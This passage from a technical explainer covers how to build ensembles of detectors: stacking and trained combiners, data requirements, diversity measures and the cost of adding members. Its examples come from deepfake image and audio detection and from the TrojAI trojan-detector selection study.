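Weights alone added 1 to 3 points, and modelling dependence added another 7 or 8. This gain is much larger than in Ahn's tests, perhaps partly because two pairs of closely related judges each supplied a third of the possible votes. Modelling dependence also requires more estimates. With six judges, the most flexible version needs 42 numbers, compared with 12 for separate error rates, and with ten judges it needs 110, compared with 20. CARE, another 2026 method that allows for shared influences on the judges, was no better than the plain mean in Ahn's tests with 50 items, and slightly better with the full data.

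Without labels, no method can reliably determine whether detectors agree because they are right or because they share an error. In WildAIGC-Bench, 37% of the fakes were each labelled real by at least 18 of the 24 detectors. A combiner that learned only from agreement would probably accept most of those fakes as genuine and give less weight to the few detectors that caught them. Even a small labelled sample can expose this mistake, if the team did not use the detectors to choose or label the items.

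## Training a second model on the detectors' outputs

A team with enough labelled examples can use stacking, which trains the combiner on the detectors' outputs, instead of choosing a voting rule or calculating weights from a formula. Wolpert introduced the method in *Stacked Generalization* (1992) and showed that some simpler methods are special cases of it. For example, averaging is stacking with a combiner that ignores the labels, and choosing the detector that did best in tests is stacking with a combiner that can only copy one of its inputs. Wolpert called such combiners "extraordinarily dumb" and thought better ones might greatly improve accuracy.

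### Building the table

The combiner learns from a table with one row for each labelled example. Each row contains each detector's score and the correct answer, as in these invented rows for three image detectors.

| Image | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.77 | Fake |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.64 | Genuine |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.79 | Fake |
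| 4 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.61 | Genuine |

Detector C scores every image here above 0.5, so its verdicts are useless, but it scores the fakes higher than the genuine images. If this pattern holds over many rows, a combiner can learn to treat C's scores as evidence of a fake only above about 0.7. It can also learn to flag an image that no detector flags at its own threshold, which a vote cannot do.

If the members are finished detectors from other teams, the team can simply fill in the table by running them on labelled images that none of them trained on. If the team trains the members itself and has only one set of labelled data, it can use cross-validation. It splits the data into ten parts, trains each member on nine of them and scores the tenth, then repeats this until every part has been scored. Each row then contains scores from models that did not train on that row's example. The team fits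 the combiner to the table, then retrains the members on all the data. For a new image, it runs the retrained members and gives their scores to the combiner.

Errors in the table of detector outputs carry over to the combiner trained on it. Singh and colleagues found several causes of such errors in the code for QUORUM, their image-detection ensemble. Running the scoring program twice duplicated every row. If a genuine picture and a fake had the same file name, one overwrote the other and left the wrong label. None of these faults produced an error message.

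### Why members must not score their own training data

Suppose detector A classifies a picture by finding the most similar picture in its training data and copying its label. On its training data, it finds the picture itself and is always right. On new pictures, it is right 70% of the time. Detector B is right 85% of the time on both sets of pictures. If the combiner trains on the detectors' scores for A's training pictures, A appears perfect and the combiner learns to follow it, so the ensemble is 70% accurate on new pictures. If the combiner instead trains on scores for pictures outside A's training data, it learns to follow B and reaches 85%.

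The danger extends beyond detectors that copy labels, because large neural networks can also fit their training data almost perfectly. The scikit-learn documentation warns of a "very high risk of overfitting" when the members and the combiner train on the same data. *Cross-study Learning* (2020) examines the same problem in ensembles whose members come from different studies and proposes procedures that avoid using the same data both to build the members and to set their weights.

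A team that downloads detectors often doesn't know exactly what data the detectors were trained on, so it can't rule out overlap with its own data, especially if it uses public collections of photographs.

### What the common combiners can express

Logistic regression is the simplest trained combiner in wide use. If z₁ to zₖ are the members' scores as log-odds, it calculates

log-odds of a true case = b + w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ

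and chooses the weights and the constant b that give the lowest cross-entropy loss on the table. With one detector, this is Platt scaling. With several, it calibrates and weights them at the same time, and it takes correlation into account. An ensemble with five scores needs only six numbers.

In logistic regression, a change in one detector's score always has the same effect on the log-odds, whatever the other detectors return. The model therefore can't learn that an alarm from detector A is reliable only when detector B's score is above 0.3.

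LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) also fits a weighted sum, but it adds a penalty proportional to |w₁| + … + |wₖ|. The penalty pulls weights towards zero and sets some to exactly zero, which drops those members from the sum. When the scores are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the standard version reduces the size of each weight by the same amount, stopping at zero. Weights of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 might become 0.75, 0.25 and 0. When two members are nearly identical, LASSO often keeps one and drops the other, and a small change in the data can change which one it keeps.

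Support vector regression predicts a number, such as 1 for a true case and 0 for a negative. It ignores errors within a chosen margin and penalises larger ones by the amount they exceed it. With a margin of 0.1, predicting 0.93 for a true case incurs no penalty, and predicting 0.7 incurs a penalty of 0.2. The simplest version is another weighted sum. Other versions use a kernel, a formula for how similar two rows of scores are, and base each prediction on the new item's similarity to selected rows in the table. These versions can fit curves and let one detector's score change how another's affects the prediction. Predictions can fall below 0 or above 1, so they need calibration before being used as probabilities.

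A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether A's score is above 0.8 and, if so, whether B's is above 0.3. Each series ends in a group of training rows, and the tree predicts the share of true cases in that group. A tree can express the rule about A and B that logistic regression can't, but a single tree can change a lot when a few training rows change. NTNU's *MA8701 Advanced methods in statistical inference and learning*, a Norwegian university course, explains that a random forest reduces this problem by bagging many trees and averaging their predictions. To make the trees differ, the forest considers only some of the scores at each test.

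Gradient boosting instead builds trees in sequence, with each new tree correcting the errors of the ones before it. QUORUM's combiner uses 100 trees, each at most three splits deep, and scales each tree's correction down to a tenth. Singh and colleagues chose this method because it accepts missing scores, but the combiner handled missing scores badly when detectors failed.

### How much data a combiner needs

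A flexible combiner can learn patterns that are due only to chance. Wolpert illustrates this with a predictor that is right 70% of the time, whatever it outputs, and a combiner that uses only the table rows with exactly the same output. If there are three such rows, there is a 22% chance that the predictor was wrong on at least two of them, in which case the combiner learns to contradict it. This lowers the combined accuracy to 61% on average. With 25 rows, the chance that the predictor was wrong on most of them is about 2%, and the combined accuracy is 69%.

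With several detectors, few rows have similar scores on all of them. Dividing each of five scores into ten bands gives 100,000 possible combinations, and a table of 2,000 rows can fill at most 2% of them. Wolpert therefore recommends combiners that are "relatively global, nonvolatile and smooth", meaning that each prediction should draw on many rows. Logistic regression does this by using every row to set every weight.

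Yet a more flexible combiner improved accuracy in Wolpert's own experiment, where the task was to predict how an English speaker would pronounce a letter in a text. One member used only the letter itself and was right 69% of the time. Two others used only the letter before or the letter after, and were right 23% and 25% of the time. A combiner that looked up similar trios of predictions was right 88% of the time. It could learn, for instance, that a certain trio usually goes with a sound that no member predicted. Much of the gain was possible because each member received information that the others didn't, whereas image detectors all receive the whole picture.

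*Issues in Stacked Generalization* (Ting and Witten, 2011; first published in 1999) compared combiners on ten data sets. The members were a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier and naive Bayes, which treats its inputs as independent. The combiners were the same three types of model and a linear regression with non-negative weights, all taking the members' probabilities as input. Only the linear combiner was reliable, beating the best member, as chosen by cross-validation, on nine data sets and tying on the tenth. The decision-tree combiner did worse than the best member on seven data sets, naive Bayes on six and nearest neighbours on four.

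The linear combiner worked better with probabilities than with verdicts. On the largest data set, which had 20,000 examples, its error rate was 20.7% with probabilities and 23.2% with verdicts. The best member's error rate was 25%. The linear combiner's advantage over a majority vote was greatest when the members differed most in accuracy. On a vowel-recognition task, one member was wrong 51% of the time and another only 2.6%. The majority vote had an error rate of 13%, while the linear combiner gave nearly all the weight to the best member and had an error rate of 2.5%.

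These results are evidence against using a single decision tree as the combiner, but they provide little evidence about forests or boosting, which Ting and Witten did not test as combiners. Ting and Witten also tried a neural network on one data set. It had the same error rate as the linear combiner but took 4,790 seconds to train, compared with 2.9 seconds. On two data sets with only 214 and 351 examples, stacking did worse than both bagging and boosting.

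Medical research gives rough figures for how much data each method needs. Silvey and Liu (2024), in *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, trained models on increasingly large samples from 16 large data sets and recorded how many examples each model needed for its AUC to come within 0.02 of its value on the full data. The median was 696 examples for logistic regression, 3,404 for random forests, 9,960 for gradient-boosted trees and 12,298 for neural networks.

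An ensemble may need fewer training examples, because it usually has only a few inputs and some of them are already good predictors. On the three data sets where boosted trees reached an AUC above 0.95, logistic regression needed 204 to 425 examples, random forests 250 to 3,265, and boosted trees 960 to 3,513. The larger samples can be worthwhile, since with the full data, boosted trees had the best AUC or tied for it on 14 of the 16 data sets, and their AUC was on average 0.028 higher than logistic regression's.

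Another way to estimate the requirement is to count true cases per input. *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry* (van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg, 2014) found that logistic regression reached a stable AUC at about 20 to 50 true cases per input. For an ensemble with five scores, that means 100 to 250 true cases, plus the negatives. Random forests, neural networks and support vector machines (the classification counterpart of support vector regression) could need more than ten times as many. By this measure, the 12 labelled models in TrojAI's language-model round of April 2024 were far too few to fit even a logistic regression on five scores.

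### A combiner fitted on other images

Singh and colleagues fitted QUORUM's original combiner on 67,231 images, a collection that no longer exists. They then tested the ensemble on 2,000 pictures of faces, half of them photographs from Flickr and half generated by StyleGAN, an image generator from 2019. The two collections shared no file names, but some images could still appear in both under different names.

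The table compares this combiner with the best single detector, with fixed rules and with two combiners refitted on the faces. The refitted combiners were evaluated with five-fold cross-validation, so each was tested only on faces left out of its training. All accuracies use a threshold of 0.5.

| Method | Fitted on | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | – | 0.9961 | 94.7% |
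| Maximum score | – | 0.9628 | 71.9% |
| Majority vote | – | 0.9685 | 85.5% |
| Mean score | – | 0.9913 | 87.1% |
| Original boosted trees | Other images | 0.9896 | 94.7% |
| Refitted boosted trees | Faces | 0.9985 | 98.1% |
| Refitted logistic regression | Faces | 0.9989 | 98.2% |

The original combiner did not beat its best member, a version of the AIDE detector trained on images from ProGAN. ProGAN and StyleGAN belong to the same family of generators, so this member specialized in the kind of fake being tested. The combiner was fitted on a different mix of images, from which it could not learn to rely on this member so heavily.

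The original combiner also ranked the faces no better than a plain average of the scores, which had a slightly higher AUC, although the difference is within the margin of error. The average was less accurate than the combiner largely because 0.5 was the wrong threshold for it, as two of the AIDE versions score most real and generated faces below 0.5. The maximum rule did worst because one member, Nonescape, wrongly flagged 396 of the 1,000 real faces.

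### Refitting on the target images

The refitted combiners learned from labelled faces, which gave them an advantage over the best single detector. To make the comparison fair, Singh and colleagues used the same labels to calibrate the detector with Platt scaling. This raised its accuracy to 96.6% and left its AUC practically unchanged at 0.9960. The refitted boosted trees still did better, making 39 errors on the 2,000 faces, compared with 68 for the calibrated detector. Their AUC was higher by 0.0025 (95% interval 0.0014 to 0.0038).

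An earlier draft of the paper concluded that one calibrated detector beats the whole ensemble. Singh and colleagues withdrew that claim because they had compared a detector calibrated on faces with a combiner fitted on other images. The corrected result favours fusion, but only for a team that has labelled examples of the kind of images it will encounter.

Boosted trees were no better than logistic regression here, which suggests that a weighted sum captured nearly all the useful information in the five scores. Tuning the trees would not have helped much either, since their AUC varied only between 0.9966 and 0.9986 across 27 settings.

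Which members contributed to the gain? Singh and colleagues removed each score in turn and refitted the boosted trees.

| Score | AUC alone | Loss of AUC when removed |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE, trained on ProGAN | 0.9961 | 0.0106 |
| Nonescape | 0.9567 | 0.0023 |
| Swin | 0.6189 | 0.0003 |
| AIDE, SD14 version | 0.8821 | 0.0001 |
| AIDE, GenImage version | 0.9208 | 0.0000 |

Removing the last three together also lowered the result by only 0.0003, so the ensemble's performance came almost entirely from two scores. Nonescape was valuable despite its many false alarms, because a trained combiner can adjust for a detector that scores too high. The SD14 and GenImage versions of AIDE share a design and gave different verdicts on only 14% of the faces, compared with 34% for an average pair. They also took up about two-thirds of the ensemble's computing time. Swin is a weak detector that its developers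 describe as a proof of concept for older generators.

### False alarms when fakes are rare

The best single detector and the original combiner each made 106 errors on the faces. The detector made 7 false alarms and 99 misses, while the combiner made 66 false alarms and 40 misses. If only 1% of images were fakes, about 57% of the detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 13% of the combiner's. Someone scanning many images, most of them genuine, would be much better off with the single detector at these thresholds.

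Refitting raises the combiner's share of correct alarms to about 33%. Its recall is 98% and its false-positive rate is 2%, both calculated from the published figures, compared with 90% and 0.7% for the detector. The higher AUC suggests that a stricter threshold could make the refitted combiner competitive, but Singh and colleagues do not report its recall at a false-positive rate of 0.7%. The detector's 57% share of correct alarms is also uncertain because it is based on only 7 false alarms. The 95% interval for its false-positive rate is about 0.3% to 1.4%, which corresponds to a share of correct alarms between 39% and 76%.

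### A difference in compression

All these results for faces have a serious weakness, which Singh and colleagues discovered only after a reviewer asked about it. A JPEG file contains a table of numbers that sets how coarsely the encoder rounds off fine detail. They checked 250 real and 250 generated faces. All the real faces had the same table, with numbers adding up to 1,483, and all the generated faces had another, adding up to 375. The real faces were therefore more heavily compressed, and a program could separate the two groups by reading the table alone.

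Compression alters the fine noise that AIDE examines, so some of its success may come from recognising compression instead of generation. Refitting makes this harder to rule out, because a combiner trained on these faces can learn to favour whichever scores vary with the difference in compression. Cross-validation does not solve this, since the same difference is present in every part of the data. Refitting improves results on this collection, but the gain may not hold for faces with matching compression.

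The second test set was 80 screenshots, 50 of real pictures and 30 of AI-generated ones, labeled by someone outside the team. The original ensemble had an AUC of 0.41 and an accuracy of 50%, below the 62.5% it would have achieved by calling every picture real. The AUC of the detector that did best on faces fell from 0.996 to 0.456. The highest AUC was 0.63, from the SD14 version of AIDE. The 95% interval for every detector and for the ensemble included 0.5, so the test had too few images to distinguish a mediocre detector from a useless one.

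Singh and colleagues first concluded that fusion made the change of images more damaging, because the ensemble's AUC fell by 0.58 and its best member's by 0.54. They withdrew this claim too, because the 95% interval for the difference between these two decreases includes zero. They did not refit the combiner on the screenshots, so it is unknown whether doing so with labelled examples would have restored its performance.

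Singh and colleagues also can't tell why performance fell. The detectors may have failed on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, or they may have lost a compression cue, since taking a screenshot rescales and recompresses both real and generated pictures. Re-encoding all 2,000 faces with the same JPEG settings and scoring them again would help separate these explanations. Singh and colleagues say this experiment would take few resources, but they have not run it.

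## Choosing which detectors to include

Removing three of QUORUM's five scores would have almost no effect, but Singh and colleagues learned this only after running every detector on 2,000 labelled faces. A team with a long list of candidates would rather choose a few and run only those. The candidates' individual error rates aren't enough to make that choice, because the second-best detector may fail on the same items as the best one.

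### Measuring how failures differ

Suppose detectors A and B both classify 100 fakes and 100 genuine photographs.

| Images | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Photographs | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| All | 151 | 19 | 19 | 11 |

Disagreement is the share of items that exactly one detector gets right, and double fault is the share that both get wrong. Two other measures compare the errors with what independence would produce. If both detectors are right on a items and wrong on d items, and only one is right on b and c items respectively, then

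Yule's Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

error correlation = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

Both are 0 when errors are independent, positive when the detectors tend to fail on the same items, and negative when they tend to fail on different ones.

| Measure | Fakes | Photographs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 20% | 18% | 19% |
| Double fault | 10% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Yule's Q | 0.75 | 0 | 0.64 |
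| Error correlation | 0.38 | 0 | 0.25 |

The detectors disagree almost equally often on fakes and photographs, although their misses are clearly correlated and their false alarms are independent. The last column pools the two classes, so it is better to calculate error correlation within each class. Pooling can even create a correlation that neither class has. If each detector misses 40% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of photographs, with independent errors in each class, the pooled errors still have a correlation of 0.12. This is because when one detector makes an error, the item is more likely to be a fake, and the other detector is also worse at fakes.

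Q and the error correlation always have the same sign, but Q is usually further from zero and can be misleading at the extremes. Suppose detector A misses 30 of 100 fakes, and detector B misses 3 of those 30 and no others. Q is then 1, its maximum, even though B catches 27 of the 30 fakes that A misses. The error correlation is 0.27.

Rank correlation compares the order of two detectors' scores, so it needs no threshold. One version, Kendall's tau, takes every pair of items and counts how many pairs the detectors put in the same order (C) and how many in opposite orders (D). Tau-b also allows for ties. If there are P pairs in total, of which the first detector ties T₁ and the second ties T₂, then

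tau-b = (C − D) / √((P − T₁)(P − T₂)).

If one detector gives four items scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7, both rank the items in the same order, with the same tie, so tau-b is 1.

Of the five measures, only disagreement and rank correlation can be computed without labels. A high rank correlation is ambiguous without them, though, because two excellent detectors both score fakes higher than photographs, so their scores correlate even if their few errors are unrelated.

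### How well the measures predict accuracy

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten measures, including disagreement, double fault, Q and error correlation, to see whether teams that score as more diverse also gain more from voting.

They began with artificial teams of three, five or nine classifiers, each right about 60% or 70% of the time, with every pair in a team about equally dependent. For these teams, each measure closely tracked the majority vote's gain over the best member, with a rank correlation of at least 0.93.

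Next, they listed all 563 ways in which three classifiers can each be right on exactly 18 of 30 items. Some pairs in a team could now be much more alike than others, and the rank correlation with the vote's accuracy fell to about 0.52 for most measures. In one team, the average error correlation was −0.06, yet the vote was right on only 17 items, one fewer than each member. Averaging over pairs hides imbalances like the one in this team, where one pair failed together on eight items and the other two pairs on three and two, so the vote failed on 13.

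The relationship was much weaker with real data. Kuncheva and Whitaker trained 14,700 teams of three classifiers to tell benign from malignant breast tumours, giving each classifier different measurements of the tumour. The correlations between the diversity measures and the majority vote's gain over the best member ranged from 0.17 to 0.38 in size. For double fault, the correlation had the wrong sign, as teams with more shared errors gained slightly more, perhaps because less accurate teams had more room to improve.

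In a final experiment with nine classifiers per team, the average correlation between the measures and accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the data and the training method. Double fault did much better than the rest in one case, correlating at −0.95 with the accuracy of the vote. In a related study of ten measures, Shipp and Kuncheva also found a reasonable correlation with voting accuracy only for double fault and for "difficulty", the variance across items in the share of members that are right. They were not surprised, because both measures are indirectly connected to accuracy (detectors that make few errors can't share many).

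Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that seeking diverse classifiers makes sense but that the available diversity measures may have no practical value in building an ensemble. Their experiments used simple classifiers, and many of the gains were small and therefore hard to predict. Still, a team with enough labels to calculate double fault can also use them to test the ensemble directly. Four candidates form only 11 ensembles of two or more members, so a team can test them all. Seventeen candidates form 131,054, and a diversity measure could help shorten that list.

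### Disagreement relative to error

A later theory compares disagreement with the error rate. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, define the disagreement-error ratio as the disagreement between two randomly drawn members divided by the members' average error rate. The benefit of voting is the fall in the error rate, from the members' average to that of the majority vote, as a share of the average. For yes-or-no questions, they prove that

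ratio − 1 ≤ benefit ≤ ratio.

Suppose the members of a large ensemble have an average error rate of 10%. If two members disagree on 15% of items, the ratio of disagreement to error is 1.5, and voting at least halves the error rate, to 5% or less. If they disagree on only 4%, the ratio is 0.4, and the vote's error rate can't be below 6%. If the average error rate is 30%, 15% disagreement doesn't guarantee any improvement, because the ratio is only 0.5.

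The lower limit requires a condition that Theisen and colleagues call competence. For any t up to one half, the share of members that are wrong about an item must lie between t and one half at least as often as it lies between one half and 1 − t. This means that narrow wins for the right answer must be at least as common as equally narrow wins for the wrong one. The condition held in nearly all their tests, with slight violations on two small language data sets.

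The ratio predicted the benefit well. Across eight combinations of model type and data set, the correlation between the ratio and the benefit was at least 0.96 in six and about 0.8 in the other two. The ratio was low for large networks that fit their training data perfectly. For example, it was below 1 on all seven tasks for ensembles of 25 copies of the language model BERT, and voting helped little.

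These results don't contradict those of Kuncheva and Whitaker, who mostly tried to predict the gain over the best member. Theisen and colleagues measure the gain over the average member, which is easier to achieve when some members are poor. Each of their ensembles contained only one type of model, so the close fit may not carry over to detectors from different teams.

### Why weak members can hurt

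The easiest way to increase disagreement is to add bad detectors. A detector that guesses by coin toss will disagree with any other detector, good or bad, on half of all items on average.

If three detectors are each 90% accurate and make independent errors, any two disagree on 18% of items, and a majority vote is right on 97.2%. Replacing two of them with detectors that are 60% accurate raises the average disagreement between pairs to 44% but lowers the vote's accuracy to 79.2%. The vote is still more accurate than the three detectors are on average (70%), but it makes about twice as many errors as the remaining 90% detector alone.

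Weak members do even more harm when they fail together. Theisen and colleagues give an extreme case in which a slight majority of the members share the same errors and the rest are perfect. If two of five detectors are perfect and the other three all miss the same 20% of fakes, the average detector misses 12% of fakes, but the vote misses 20%. The two kinds of detector disagree on all the fakes that the vote misses, but this doesn't improve the vote because the detectors that are right are always outnumbered.

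A trained combiner is less vulnerable to useless detectors than a plain vote because it can give them weights near zero, but it needs labelled examples to learn which weak detectors are useful.

### The TrojAI selection study

The TrojAI programme's final report describes an attempt to build small ensembles from a large pool of trojan detectors. The researchers combined the detectors' scores using a random forest. They fitted it on the scores for each round's test models, then measured its cross-entropy loss on the holdout models.

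In round 3, the first step was to discard every detector with a loss of 0.44 or more on the test models, which left 17 from three teams. The five from Team A returned only two or three different values, such as 0.1 for "probably clean" and 0.9 for "probably trojaned". Team B's nine detectors each returned between 5 and 11 different values, and Team C's three gave each of the 288 test models a different score.

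Choosing detectors by dropping those that contributed least to a forest of all 17 would have been hard, because none had high permutation importance. This is how much the forest's accuracy falls when someone shuffles one detector's scores among the AI models. The researchers attribute the lack of high importance to the similar detectors that each team had submitted, since a near-duplicate can make up for the one with shuffled scores.

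They therefore grouped similar detectors first, using one minus tau-b as the distance between two detectors. Tau-b is a rank measure, which suits a random forest because each split in a tree depends on the order of the scores, not their size. The clustering method starts with every detector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters that contain the closest pair. The researchers kept only the lowest-loss detector from each cluster.

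Clustering gave a candidate ensemble for every number of clusters. For each size from 2 to 10, the researchers fitted 100 forests and tested each tree on models left out of its own training sample. Accuracy stopped improving at seven or eight detectors, so they chose seven. They then repeatedly removed the detector with the lowest permutation importance until four remained, one from Team A, two from Team B and one from Team C.

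The group of seven included three detectors each from Teams B and C but only one from Team A, and importance testing then removed two of Team C's three. The researchers suspected that their distance measure had favoured Team C, so as a last step they tried adding two more detectors from Team A. Both had borderline importance, and the researchers kept one, which brought the final ensemble to five.

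In round 6, seven detectors qualified, four from Team B and three from Team C. Clustering selected two from each team, and no removals or corrections were necessary. The table gives the loss on the holdout models, with the number of detectors in brackets.

| Detectors in the forest | Round 3 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All that qualified | 0.148 (17) | 0.203 (7) |
| Selected ensemble | 0.149 (5) | 0.218 (4) |
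| Team A only | 0.295 (5) | – |
| Team B only | 0.233 (9) | 0.280 (4) |
| Team C only | 0.380 (3) | 0.329 (3) |

In round 3, the five selected detectors did practically as well as all 17. In round 6, the four selected detectors did slightly worse than all seven but were more dependable. When the researchers repeated the fit and the test on 1,000 random subsets of the data, the worst loss was 0.327 with the four and 0.499 with all seven.

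Combining detectors from different teams mattered more than adding detectors. Team B's nine detectors had a loss of 0.233, compared with 0.149 for five detectors from three teams. However, the study compared forests only with other forests and did not report the individual detectors' losses on the holdout models. A separate TrojAI comparison over nine rounds, which included individual detectors' losses and used other combiners, was less favourable to ensembles.

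The distance measure may favour Team C because it tends to overstate differences between finely graded detectors and understate differences between yes-or-no detectors. Suppose two finely graded detectors both rank 144 trojaned models above 144 clean ones, but each orders the models within the two groups at random. Either detector separates the groups perfectly, so a forest gains almost nothing from having both, yet the distance between them is about 0.5. Now suppose two yes-or-no detectors each flag half of the models but disagree on 10% of them. Their distance is only 0.2, even though one of the two must be wrong about each model on which they disagree. In round 3, the clustering would have had to select 13 detectors before it included three from Team A.

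### Four face detectors on six data sets

A team at MIT had only four candidate detectors, so it could test every combination. In the master's thesis *Development of Ensemble Strategies for Generalization in Deepfake Image Detection*, Wagh (2025) reports that ensembles of similar detectors brought little benefit, while ensembles of complementary ones were significantly better. Zen's companion thesis, *Deepfake Face Detection*, reached much the same conclusion about detectors trained on the same or different families of fakes.

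In *Ensemble-Based Biometric Verification* (2025), a paper from the same group, different detectors did best on different kinds of fake. DCT (0.1) and DCT (0.5), both versions of one design that checks an image for unusual frequencies, did best on faces from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. MesoNet did best on face swaps, and Dolos on faces from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The six data sets covered all three kinds of fake. The combiner was a random forest of nine small trees.

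The two DCT versions together were slightly less accurate than DCT (0.1) alone but had higher recall on every data set. The data sets contained equal numbers of real and fake images, so the false-positive rate must have risen by more than recall did. Lowering the threshold of DCT (0.1) might have had a similar effect without a second detector.

DCT (0.1) and Dolos together were over 3% more accurate than the two DCT versions. The pair did better than DCT (0.1) alone on the diffusion images and one of the face-swap sets, but clearly worse on two of the three GAN sets. As the paper points out, a bank that mostly encounters GAN faces might therefore be better off with DCT (0.1) alone.

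MesoNet combined slightly better with DCT (0.1) than Dolos did. Both are specialists, but Dolos gave every image the same label on four of the six data sets, while MesoNet could still separate some real and fake images outside its speciality. A detector's behaviour on inputs it handles badly therefore also matters.

Combining all four detectors gave the highest accuracy, about 80%. On each data set, the ensemble's curve of recall against false-positive rate roughly matched that of the best single detector. Its advantage was therefore that nobody had to specify in advance what kind of fake to expect. But the forest was trained on 80% of every data set and tested on the rest, so these results do not show how it would handle a new kind of fake.

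### Type and number in speech detection

A team that trains its own detectors can try to make them different. *UZH-CL at ArA-DF 2026*, which describes a system for detecting fake Arabic speech, varied the pretrained backbone, how much of it the team retrained, the training recordings, and the distortions added to them. One of its detectors had an equal error rate of 0.04% on recordings like those it trained on, but 9.3% and 17.3% on the two final test sets. Candidates therefore need a hard test, because detectors that make almost no errors on familiar data can't be compared there, either by accuracy or by how they fail.

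Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection*, argue that the type of backbone matters more than the number. They entered the ImageCLEF 2026 competition, in which teams had to tell real recordings from synthetic speech. They left each backbone unchanged, trained a logistic regression on its output, and averaged the resulting probabilities with fixed weights.

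The team's first detector used WavLM, a speech model from Microsoft, and had an AUC of 0.9985 on its own data. The team tried using different layers of the network, distorting the training recordings, averaging over short clips, and recalibrating, but none of these helped. Adding a second backbone, XLS-R, raised the AUC to 0.9992. The two detectors disagreed on only 148 of 10,080 competition files. The team linked most of these files to the hardest type of fake, which mixes speech from four generators.

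The team then compared six backbones on these hardest fakes. Four of them (XLS-R, HuBERT, Whisper and x-vector) gave very similar scores, with correlations of at least 0.93 between every pair and 0.97 between XLS-R and HuBERT. WavLM's scores were somewhat different, correlating at about 0.81 with three of those four. ECAPA-TDNN, a network for recognising speakers, was the most distinctive, and its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with WavLM's. Adding more backbones from the group of four raised the ensemble's average correlation from 0.857 to 0.891.

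These groupings were hard to predict from how the models were trained, so choosing detectors requires comparing their scores. Whisper transcribes speech and x-vector identifies speakers, yet their scores were close to those of models trained quite differently. Kim, Kim and Woo had expected x-vector to resemble ECAPA-TDNN, because both learn to identify speakers, but this was one of their three wrong predictions out of five.

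The team's figures only partly support the claim that diversity explains the gains. In a harder test, they added real recordings of 40 more speakers to the training data. The table gives the AUC on the hardest fakes.

| Backbones | AUC |
|---|---|
| WavLM | 0.9619 |
| XLS-R | 0.9847 |
| x-vector | 0.9982 |
| WavLM and XLS-R | 0.9819 |
| WavLM, XLS-R, ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector | 0.9988 |

Kim, Kim and Woo emphasise that four backbones beat two by 0.0168, and their resampling tests suggest that the improvement is real. But x-vector alone was almost as good as all four, and the pair was worse than XLS-R alone. Adding the distinctive ECAPA-TDNN to the pair raised the AUC by only about 0.009. The most valuable addition was x-vector, which came from the crowded group but performed well on the new recordings. Accuracy seems to have mattered at least as much as distinctiveness here.

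In the competition, the four-backbone system caught every fake made by other participants but wrongly flagged 11.25% of the real recordings in a held-out set. The team also labelled every file with a sampling rate other than 16 kHz as fake, so these results don't measure the ensemble alone, and that rule may account for many of the false alarms.

### When another member is worth its cost

An extra member has to catch enough additional true cases to pay for itself. Let p be the share of true cases, and let Δr and Δf be the changes in the ensemble's recall and false-positive rate when the member joins. If an extra catch is worth V, an extra false alarm costs F, and running the member on one item costs k, the member is worth running when

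p × Δr × V > (1 − p) × Δf × F + k.

This formula does not include the member's own recall. A detector with 20% recall that catches mostly what the others miss can therefore add more than one with 90% recall that catches only what the ensemble already catches.

Suppose 1% of images are fakes, and adding a detector raises the ensemble's recall by 2 percentage points without changing its false-positive rate. The ensemble then catches two more fakes in every 10,000 images. If the new detector costs a tenth of a cent per image, checking those 10,000 images costs $10, or $5 per extra fake caught. If only one image in 10,000 were a fake, each extra catch would cost $500.

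Handling a detector's false alarms can cost far more than running it. If 1% of images were fakes, adding B-Free to Gemini under the "any" rule, as in WildAIGC-Bench, could produce more than 20 extra false alarms for every extra fake caught. Someone would have to check those, which would probably cost more than running B-Free.

To estimate Δr and Δf, a team can fit the combiner with and without the member, set both thresholds to the same false-positive rate, and compare recall on labelled data. Refitting matters because shuffling one detector's scores in a forest trained with them does not show how well a forest trained without them would do.

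Confirming a small gain takes many labelled images. With 200 labelled fakes, a gain of 2 percentage points in recall is four images. Even if the new ensemble catches four fakes that the old one missed and misses none that the old one caught, two equally good ensembles that disagreed on four fakes would produce this result by chance one time in 16. The risk of a false gain grows when a team tries many combinations and keeps the best, so the chosen combination needs to be tested again on holdout data not used to choose it.

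Each added member increases computing cost, but not necessarily delay. If the members run in parallel, an answer takes as long as the slowest member plus the combiner. In *Ensemble-Based Biometric Verification*, MesoNet took an average of 78 milliseconds per image and the combiner at most about 3. A fifth member no slower than MesoNet would add almost no delay, but the team would still have to pay to run it on every image.

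## Detector choice for each input, and missing outputs

The MIT ensemble ran all four of its specialist face detectors on every image and combined their outputs the same way each time. A program that first identified the type of image could run only the specialist suited to it. The program would also need a rule for images on which a detector returns no score.

### Accuracy on similar past inputs

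In dynamic selection, the program keeps a set of labelled images and a record of which detectors were right on each. For a new image, it finds the most similar labelled images, called the region of competence, and compares the detectors' records on them. *On Meta-Learning for Dynamic Ensemble Selection* (2018) describes several versions. Overall local accuracy (OLA) picks the detector that was right most often on the similar images. Local classifier accuracy (LCA) does this for one class label, such as "fake". KNORA keeps every detector that was right on all the similar images.

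*Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN* (2018) points out that OLA, unlike a majority vote, can succeed when only one member is accurate in the region. OLA also takes little compute, because only the chosen detector has to run on the new image.

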